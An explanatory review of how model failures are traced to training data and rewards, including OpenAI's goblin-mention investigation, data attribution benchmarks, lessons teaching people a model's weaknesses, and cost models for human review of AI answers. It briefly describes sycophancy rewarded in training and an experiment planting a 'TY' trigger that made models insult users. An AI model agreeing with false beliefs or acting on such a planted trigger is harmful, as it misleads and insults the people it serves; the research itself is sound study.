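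Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias by finding the direction in a reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones and removing it. The same approach worked for the bias against expressing uncertainty, but not for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a model agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop preference training from increasing sycophancy. In the Sydney example, if agreeing scores one point too high, the penalty is one point. They did not train a model with this penalty, and they warn that it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A detector that mistook polite corrections for agreement would penalize those too, and the model might learn to be blunt instead of accurate.

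## Tracing one failure back to its source

Comparing checkpoints can show which training stage a failure came from, but not which reward or examples produced it. OpenAI tried to find that more specific cause after its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check for those too. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. A very rare word would still be rare after a 175% rise, and OpenAI was not alarmed.

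With GPT-5.4, mentions rose further. OpenAI then compared responses by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT, and found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Dividing one share by the other shows how over-represented this category was:

over-representation = 66.7% / 2.5% ≈ 27

Nerdy responses therefore had about 27 times their proportional share of goblin mentions, and they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, about 200 would be in the 2,500 Nerdy responses, or one for every 12.5 responses. The other 100 would be in the remaining 97,500 responses, or one for every 975.

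The system prompt, the hidden text that defines a personality, explains part of this because it included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. But neither explains why mentions kept rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the reinforcement learning used to train models to adopt personalities.

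OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Both answers in each comparison addressed the same task, so differences in what users ask about cannot explain the result.

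The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though from a much lower level without the prompt.

OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. If rewarded answers mention goblins more often, some of those answers end up in the examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

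OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI gave Codex a stopgap instruction. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction banned mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

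### What OpenAI's account can establish

Only OpenAI can see ChatGPT's traffic, rewards and training data, so nobody else could have done this investigation. OpenAI's records are good evidence that the goblins were concentrated in one setting and that one reward favored them, but weaker evidence that the reward caused the habit. To show that, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and it doesn't describe such a test.

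The repairs don't settle the question either. Mentions of goblins fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but they would have fallen by about two-thirds even if the model had stayed the same, because the responses with the most goblins were gone. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so a fall in mentions would not show which change caused it.

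Outsiders can confirm the symptom more easily than the cause. Gizmodo reported that some users were seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation", but such complaints do not show how common the word was overall. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and public discussion up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

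Researchers can at least test whether such a habit can spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then counted mentions under other prompts that contained no request for them. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under that prompt and 51% under the others. When the training prompt was the more distinctive Playful Mentor, the rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

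A habit can therefore spread beyond the prompt it was learned under, but how far depends on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that it generally spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one. If Nerdy worked like Playful Mentor, most mentions of goblins should have been confined to Nerdy answers, and the reuse of answers in later training would be a more important route for the habit's spread. However, the small models learned from written examples rather than rewards, and the habit may spread differently in reinforcement learning.

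### What data attribution tries to measure

OpenAI's investigation started from a setting that contained most of the failures, but many failures are not concentrated in one setting. For example, if a model gives Na as the chemical symbol for silver, the error may appear for every user and in every style of answer. Data attribution is meant for these cases. It estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output.

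It asks a counterfactual question: how would the output change if developers removed one example and trained the model again? For a training example z and an output q, the answer is:

effect(z, q) = loss on q without z − loss on q with z

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the output. Suppose the model gives "Na" a probability of 80%, but 60% after retraining without one example. The loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51, so the example's effect is 0.29. A positive effect means the example made the output more likely.

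*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining the model without an example as the gold standard for measuring that example's effect, but this takes a new training run for every example. For 1,000 fine-tuning examples and a ten-minute run, that is about a week of computing. For a pretraining corpus of a billion documents, it would take a billion runs. Removing one example at a time can also miss the cause. If 50 documents state the same false fact, the model may still learn it from any 49 of them, so each document would appear to have no effect.

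Most methods therefore estimate the effect from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters, showing how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training on an example moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. If the same move also lowers the loss on the output, the example made the output more likely. In the simplest version, which is one of 12 methods that Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compare, the score is the product of the two gradients:

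influence(z, q) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Imagine a model with only two parameters and an output whose gradient is (2, −1):

| Training example's gradient | Calculation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) | 7 |
| (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | 2 × (−2) + (−1) × 1 | −5 |

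Training on the first example makes the output more likely, the second has almost no effect, and the third makes it less likely. A more elaborate method, the influence function, also corrects for how the gradients change as the parameters move. For a model with a billion parameters, the exact correction would need a table with a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers approximate it.

### Finding planted errors

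To test an attribution method, researchers can plant bad examples in the training data and check whether the method finds them. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed 100 examples that wrongly called silver Na into 900 ordinary ones. Three open models fine-tuned on the mixture repeated the error on 80% to 87% of new questions about silver. Models fine-tuned only on clean data never did, so the planted examples as a group caused the error.

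The researchers' own method, representation gradient tracing, describes each example with two shorter lists of numbers instead of the gradients of all the parameters. The first list is the model's internal representation at the end of the prompt. The second is how the representation at the start of the answer would have to change to make that answer more likely. The method joins the two lists into one vector and ranks training examples by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the output's vector.

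The table gives the share of planted examples among the 100 that each method ranked highest. Random choice would score 10%.

| Model | Influence function | LoGra, the best rival | Representation gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 39% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 45% | 98% |

In another test, 250 of 5,000 training prompts began with "TY" and had an insult in the answer. These planted examples made up at least 99.9% of the new method's top 100, compared with at most 10% for the other methods tested. On one model, the new method took 22 minutes, while the influence function took 20 hours.

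These tests are easier than they look, because the planted examples share a word with the output. A search for "Na" or "TY" would probably have found most of them, but Li and colleagues compared their method only with gradient-based ones. They also acknowledge that they used curated fine-tuning sets and did not test subtle biases that build up over many examples.

### Asking the question in reverse

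Berdoz and colleagues turn the counterfactual around and measure how training on the output would affect the model's loss on the training examples. They make two copies of the model and adjust one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely, in ten small steps each. The score for a training example x is the difference between its losses under the two copies:

score(x) = |loss on x under copy 1 − loss on x under copy 2|

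The method assumes that the training examples most affected by training the model on an output are also the ones that contributed most to that output. In one test, a small model trained on Wikipedia wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome". The method's top result was a Wikipedia article containing that exact phrase.

Such sentences have no known source to check against. The researchers therefore trained the model for one more step on the examples that each method ranked highest, and measured how much the probability of the sentence changed, up or down. They did this for the Wikipedia model and for one trained on old books from Project Gutenberg:

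| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 2% | 9% | 43% | 43% |
| Shared words (BM25) | 159% | 68% | 76% | 104% |
| Similar embeddings (Gecko) | 44% | 15% | 128% | 259% |
| Gradients (TrackStar) | 4% | 10% | 62% | 61% |
| Reversed question | 134% | 77% | 98% | 471% |

The reversed method did best with 20 examples. With only one example, BM25 did better on Wikipedia, and embeddings did better on the books. BM25 is a search formula from the 1990s that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

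One extra training step is only a proxy for training without an example, so Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the book model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest. The loss on the generated text rose more when they removed their own method's choices than when they removed those of the other three methods. Retraining tests the effect of removal directly, but they did this only for groups of examples and four outputs, in a model trained on about two million tokens. Their method also has to process the whole training set twice for each output, which they consider impractical for the largest models.

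### Different methods, different culprits

Schoenegger and Roth tested whether attribution methods rank training examples in a similar order, as they would if they measured the same thing. They compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models of up to eight billion parameters. The methods belong to four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

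The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for shared words and embeddings. The pattern changed little from one model to another.

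Inspecting the results helps explain the disagreements. Word matching often picked examples that shared only an instruction template. Gradients, embeddings and internal states sometimes grouped safety refusals with questions about when the model's knowledge ends, even though the topics were unrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth did not test which family of methods was right, but they warn that using only one may give an incomplete view. For instance, a company accused of copying a book could try several methods and publish results only from the one that gave the book a low score.

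### Resemblance and cause

A training example can resemble an output without having caused it. The examples that mention goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data probably strengthened the model's habit of mentioning them, but earlier models had written many of these examples because they already had the habit. An attribution method could correctly rank these examples first and still miss the reward, because it ranks only training examples.

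*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training documents that cause an answer from those that only resemble the question. The researchers taught a model invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so only the documents that taught a fact could have caused a correct answer about it. They then added decoys, which had the same wording as the test question but described a different function.

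The decoys reduced the success of TRAK, a well-known gradient method, to almost zero. TRAK also did worse when facts were repeated. It ranked the right document first about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but when each fact had 50, fewer than 10% of its top 50 results were correct. BM25 did well throughout, but mainly because each invented function had a unique name.

The gradient methods failed partly because the evidence in a document is usually confined to a few words, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The standard loss makes this worse because it multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact and gives the key word a probability of 99%, that word's gradient shrinks by a factor of 100.

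Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with decoys, the two changes raised the share of correct documents found by the simple gradient product from 1% to 100%. They also tested the first change on a separate set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. Accuracy on the facts dropped by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the corrected one, so the documents at the top of the corrected ranking mattered more to the model's answers.

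Broader behaviors are harder to trace. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four open models declined to answer unanswerable questions. One example predicted to encourage declining was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, paired with a refusal explaining that she is fictional. The researchers then retrained the models after either deleting the selected examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or counting them twice. The effects were unstable, no better than those of random examples, and sometimes the opposite of the prediction.

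Rewriting the answers to the same examples worked much better. When the new answers declined to respond, the models declined more often, and when the new answers gave a definite response, they declined less often. Both effects were larger than when the researchers rewrote random examples. A similar test on harmful requests gave these safety scores for OLMo 2 7B, where higher is better:

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Examples predicted to encourage refusal | Random examples |
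|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Deleted | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Counted twice | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Rewriting the training examples identified by influence scores was a good way to change the model's behavior, but it also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Deleting those examples made little difference, so their original answers were not responsible for the behavior.

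Yu and colleagues may have succeeded where Luo and colleagues did not because a single fact can depend on a few documents, while a habit such as declining to answer can come from thousands of examples and from pretraining. If so, the model can relearn the habit from the remaining data, which may also be why deleting examples did not reduce OLMo 3's sycophancy.

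## Teaching people where a model fails

A person who has learned a model's weaknesses must still recognise when a new question belongs to one of them, and must have some better way of answering it. Stringham and colleagues divide the attempt to teach this into four steps:

1. Run the model on a dataset and separate its wrong answers from its right ones.
2. Use an automated method to describe, in plain language, the kinds of question it often gets wrong.
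3. Turn each description into guidance, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable", and have people learn and practise it.
4. Test whether those people now make better use of the model.

### The first full trial

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, were the first to carry out all four steps. They designed IntegrAI to find groups of prompts on which people rely on a model too much or too little, so they first had to find out what people do without any lessons. For one task, 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, first alone and then with the help of an image model. The researchers recorded each time someone chose to use the model's answer. IntegrAI then looks for groups with a high gain:

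gain = errors under people's current habits − errors if they followed a new rule

The rule for a group is either to always use the model's answer or to always ignore it. If people make 30 errors on 100 night-time photographs and would make 18 by always using the model's answer, the gain is 12 fewer errors.

Each lesson covered one group. Participants answered an example from the group while seeing the model's answer, then learned whether they and the model were right. Next they saw a description of the group, the rule, the accuracy of people and of the model, and similar examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

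In the main trial, participants judged 20 photographs each. In a second trial, they answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with the help of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the model whenever a test item fell into one of the groups.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
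| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with model, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with model, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the photographs by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. They made no significant difference on MMLU, where the standard errors imply a 95% interval from a loss of about five points to a gain of about four. The lessons may have helped a little on MMLU, but probably less than they did on the photographs.

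It is unclear what made the successful lessons work. Another set of participants received simpler lessons on groups found by Domino, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson could be due to chance. Some of IntegrAI's descriptions were also very broad, such as "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photograph taken from a car. Participants may have gained more from practising with feedback than from learning the categories.

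Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result on MMLU. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so they had few chances to improve on its answers. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some of these stated that the question lacked necessary information, so even people without lessons could see when to be careful. Stringham and colleagues' tests of IntegrAI, described earlier, suggest a third reason, that its descriptions were too inaccurate to be worth teaching.

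The comparison group also received some teaching. Everyone first read a card with the model's overall accuracy, and for the photographs the card also listed its accuracy in several categories. People couldn't use some of that information. The image model was right 62% of the time when a photograph contained one to four traffic lights and 86% when it contained none, but a person still looking for a traffic light doesn't know which figure applies.

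### When a correct warning cannot improve the answer

The trial measured joint accuracy, the share of questions that a person and a model answer correctly together. This can stay the same even if people learn exactly where the model fails. Suppose a person who would otherwise accept every answer from the model starts ignoring it in one weak category:

change in joint accuracy = s × (h − m)

Here s is the share of all questions that fall in the category, m is the model's accuracy there, and h is the person's own accuracy there. Suppose the category makes up 20% of the questions and the model gets 40% of them right:

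| Person's own accuracy in the category | Change in joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| 70% | +6 points |
| 40% | none |
| 25%, by guessing among four options | −3 points |

The person has learned the same true fact about the model in each case, but whether it helps depends on what they can do instead of relying on the model. Someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague has a much higher h than someone who has to guess, so a test that doesn't allow outside help can understate the value of a warning. A low joint score can therefore mean either that people failed to learn the warning or that they learned it but had no better answer.

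### Predicting when the model will be wrong

Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the MMLU trial with a different measure. For each of 20 questions, 20 participants said whether they would use the model, would not use it or were uncertain, and gave a reason. They did not have to answer the questions themselves. They then learned the descriptions from the earlier trial and judged the same questions again. Fifteen of the questions came from that trial. The researchers added five that fitted none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the guidance too widely.

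Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher after the lessons. The result was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large, with a Cohen's d of 0.88. In other words, the average gain was 0.88 times the standard deviation of the individual gains. But some participants still judged as few as a quarter of the questions correctly, and the results varied widely by subject:

| Subject | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
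|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Questions that fitted no description | 0% | 63% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Scores improved in nine subjects, and the descriptions named eight of these. They named none of the four subjects in which scores fell, so participants had to decide whether a description applied. One description covered questions "related to sociology", on which the model usually did well. Before the lessons, participants expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios. Afterwards they expected it to fail on only three, probably because they took moral scenarios to be part of sociology.

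The opposite mistake seems to have happened in statistics. After learning that the model was weak at mathematical questions involving calculations, participants expected it to succeed on 10 statistics questions, down from 16. Statistics does involve calculation, so the description was at least as much at fault as the people who applied it, and descriptions need to state where a weakness ends.

Even a person who places every question in the right category will make many wrong predictions about when the model will fail. In a category that only just meets Stringham and colleagues' cutoff for a weakness, the model still answers about two in three questions correctly, so someone who predicted failure on every question would usually be wrong. A warning about such a category is a useful reason to check an answer, even though the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

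The scoring may also exaggerate the overall improvement. On the five added questions, participants had to recognise that no description applied, which nobody could do before learning the descriptions. A rise from 0% to 63% on five of 20 questions would add about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 20 points for participants without a graduate background in computer science and 11 points for the others, so much of the improvement may come from those five questions.

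The study had no control group that judged the questions twice without lessons, so it did not measure how much scores rise when people simply think about the same questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried to recruit strangers online, but some gave nonsensical reasons or misunderstood the task. After rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six responses. The study is therefore good evidence that attentive people can learn guidance about a model in about an hour, but weak evidence about ordinary users. Its descriptions concern GPT-3.5, so people would need new ones for a current model.

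### Putting the description beside the question

One way to keep people from misapplying a description is to show it only with the questions it fits. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera et al. (2023) tested this with 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some participants worked alone, some saw answers from a supposed AI system, and some also saw descriptions of its weaknesses.

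The researchers chose the system's answers to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 items, including ten from two weak categories where the system was right only 40% or 20% of the time. In the third condition, a note beside each of these ten items gave the system's accuracy on that type of item.

Participants who saw the notes did significantly better on the reviews and the birds than those who worked alone, but not on the satellite images, where people already scored about 90% without help. These participants also saw the system's answers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notes. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than that of people who saw the answers without notes in any of the three tasks. The notes clearly helped in only one category where the system was weak, two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell these birds apart on their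 own, but did worse when they saw the system's answers without a note.

The woodpecker results fit the formula for joint accuracy because people could use their own, better answers. The hotel review results are harder to explain. Participants working alone judged only 56% of reviews correctly, but since every review was either real or fake, they could have been right 80% of the time by reversing the system's answer when the note gave its accuracy as 20%. The notes did not significantly improve accuracy on those reviews. People may not have thought of reversing the answer, or may not have trusted the figure. With about 25 people in each condition and five items per weak category, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

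This experiment's results are weaker than *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports. The review cites the experiment as showing that descriptions of where a system fails improved reliance in all three tasks. It also finds such specific descriptions more promising than general warnings that a model can make mistakes.

### General warnings and feedback

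Recent trials of general warnings have found little effect on what people do. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026), Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

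The students rarely followed the advice in either condition, so the warning had little room to reduce their reliance. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval that includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds that a student would change a diagnosis. The trial therefore does not show that warnings fail with people who trust a model too much.

More detailed warnings can change attitudes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared the usual one-line disclaimer with cards about the risks of language models, each with an example conversation about health. Among 500 people, those who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, against 3.13 for the others. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. The cards also reduced people's preference for a language model over a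 search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

People can trust a language model less without getting better at judging when to trust it. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of every answer will reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people relied less on wrong answers.

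A model's errors can still mislead people after longer training. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse at diagnosis than those whose suggestions had no errors. All the physicians had taken the course, so the comparison does not show whether the course reduced the harm. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. The workshop taught general habits of questioning an answer rather than the weaknesses of a particular model.

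People might also learn a model's weaknesses by using it, but this seems to require finding out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five difficult questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, some chatbots always argued for the correct answer and others always argued for the wrong one. The researchers then measured how often the chatbot persuaded people in the fifth:

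| Did people see the correct answers? | Chatbot that had always been right | Chatbot that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Without the correct answers, people did not learn to distrust the unreliable chatbot. Most of the questions were too hard for them to judge its arguments easily. People are most likely to want a model's help with such questions, and outside an experiment they may never see the correct answers. The lessons in the 2023 trial included the correct answers, which may be part of why even the simpler version appeared to help.

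A chatbot that is wrong about everything should be easier to recognise than one that is weak in a single category, because the second chatbot's errors are mixed with correct answers on other subjects. Researchers have done little to test whether warnings can teach people to recognise a weakness in a single category. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the questions to see whether people check a model's answers more carefully in categories where it is more likely to be wrong.

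## Deciding which answers a person should review

An organization that uses a language model can send some of the model's answers to a person for review before anyone acts on them. Many papers call this escalation or deferral. Unlike a warning, this does not depend on every user remembering where the model is weak. But reviews take time and reviewers miss errors, so reviewing more answers is not always better.

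### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an answer has probability p of being wrong, an uncorrected error costs L, and a review costs k. Let a be the chance that a reviewer who receives a wrong answer corrects it. The expected costs are:

cost without review = p × L

cost with review = k + p × (1 − a) × L

The second cost is lower when

p × a × L > k

An answer is therefore worth reviewing when its probability of error is above k/(a × L).

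In the earlier example, a model gets 200 of 1,000 prompts wrong, and 50 of those errors are in a weak category of 100 prompts. If an error costs $8, a review costs $2 and reviewers correct every error, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. Review is therefore worthwhile for the weak category, which has an error rate of 50%, but not for the other prompts, which have an error rate of about 17%.

| Policy | Reviewers correct every error | Reviewers correct 40% of errors |
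|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Review the weak category | $1,400 | $1,640 |
| Review everything | $2,000 | $2,960 |

In the second column, reviewers correct only 20 of the 50 errors in the weak category. That saves $160, but the reviews cost $200. Reviewers would have to correct at least half of the errors for the category to be worth reviewing.

Reviewers can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If they correct 60% of the errors in the weak category, they save $240, which is $40 more than the reviews cost. But if they also spoil one in ten of the 50 correct answers, the five new errors cost $40 and cancel the gain.

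A partial check can be worthwhile when a full one is not. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written briefs that contained nine financial figures. The reviewer was told that looking up a figure took three minutes and that missing an error wasted ten hours. Looking up all nine takes 27 minutes, so it saves time when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. With only one lookup, the reviewer caught a third of the planted errors. It picked the faulty figure 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random lookup would. At that catch rate, one lookup saves time when the error rate is above 1.5%.

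### When an error cannot be undone

The figure of $8 per error applies only if someone can correct the mistake later. Suppose instead that a model approves requests to delete customer records that have no backup. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong and each wrong deletion costs $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per approval. Even if reviewers correct only 40% of the errors, a $2 review would save an average of $20 per approval. A category can therefore need review even when the model is right 99.9% of the time. The review has to happen before the deletion, because the records can't be recovered afterwards.

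Even with this review, the expected loss is $30 per approval. A second reviewer who caught 40% of what the first one missed would reduce it to $18. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since two people tend to overlook the same things. If the remaining loss is too high, the organization should not let the model approve deletions at all.

An average can also hide a loss that an organization could not survive. Losing $10 on one answer in ten and losing $10,000 on one answer in 10,000 both cost an average of $1 per answer. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets an organization set a separate limit on severe losses, such as a limit on the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 1% of answers, that average is $10 in the first example and $100 in the second.

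### Category rules and scores for each answer

A category rule sends a reviewer every answer to a certain kind of prompt. It is easy to explain and audit, and it can alert the right specialist before the model has answered. But it treats all 100 prompts in the weak category alike, and it misses the 150 errors outside that category.

The alternative is to estimate the chance of error for each answer and review those above the threshold. Suppose a score divides the weak category into 50 answers with 40 errors and 50 with 10, and also flags 150 answers from the other categories, 75 of them wrong. Reviewing the first 50 and these 150 would cost $400. If reviewers caught every error, 85 errors would remain, costing $680. The total would be $1,080, compared with $1,400 for the category rule.

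That gain is possible only if the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model's stated confidence may not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their incorrect ones. For some incorrect answers, a model's confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model itself.

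No published study appears to have compared a category rule with confidence scores on the same answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) comes closest. It trained models to predict from past results whether a language model's answer was right. These predictors did better than the probabilities that models of the same size and larger assigned to their own answers. They did so partly by learning which types of question a model tends to get right, so a prompt's category probably adds information that confidence scores lack. An organization can use both by adding the category's past error rate as an input to the score.

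### Predicting errors in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built such a score for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post breaks a rule. The model answers "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the rule is unclear", and states its confidence. A second, much simpler model then predicts whether the answer is right, using the stated confidence, the two "unsure" answers, and the probability the language model gave each possible answer.

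Bachar and colleagues also suggest that organizations act on the "unsure" answers by sending senior reviewers the posts with too little evidence, and using the posts that expose an unclear rule to improve that rule.

Bachar and colleagues tested the method on about 900 moderation decisions per model, 150 of them wrong. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of an error, based on reviewers' pay and the expected loss of business from errors. For GPT-4o mini, the combined score sent 148 answers to review, while the best single signal, the gap in probability between the top two answers, sent 331. They report that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for no review.

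The $38 is not the full bill, however. With M as the cost of a missed error and R as the cost of a review, their formula is:

cost = M × missed errors + (R − M) × caught errors + R × unnecessary reviews

The first term already leaves out the errors that reviewers catch, but the second subtracts their cost again, so each caught error counts twice as a saving. The 150 errors cost $127 without review, or about 85 cents each, so a review costs about 54 cents. At that price, the 148 reviews alone would cost $80.

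The published figures imply that reviewers caught about 100 errors with the combined score and 103 with the single signal. These are the costs if each caught error counts once:

| Policy for GPT-4o mini | Answers reviewed | Published cost | Cost of reviews and missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best single signal | 331 | $132 | about $219 |
| Combined score | 148 | $38 | about $123 |

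The combined score is still far better than the single signal, because it catches almost as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only about $4 compared with no review. This saving assumes reviewers correct every error they receive, and it would disappear if they corrected fewer than about 95%.

Results were mixed on a harder set of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. By the published formula, the combined score lowered the cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22. For two Qwen models and a Llama model, it did no better than the best single signal. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, using the combined score cost $45, more than the $42 for no review, despite the double counting.

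### How much review a target requires

Some organizations cannot easily put a price on an error but can say what share of cases must end correctly. READY, a framework that Chatrath and colleagues developed at Scale AI, searches for the cheapest review policy that meets such a target.

The researchers tested it on 750 audits of patient records with 16 AI agents. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The policy accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. The share of cases that end correctly is:

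reliability = accepted share × accuracy on accepted cases + reviewed share × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases, aiming five points above the target to allow for luck. They then tested that threshold on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target of 76%. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

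| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Share of cases reviewed | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases, implied by the other figures | 78% | 84% |
| Reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

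Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence was a better predictor of its mistakes. Across the 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, so an agent's benchmark score is little help in judging how well its confidence can be used to choose which verdicts to review.

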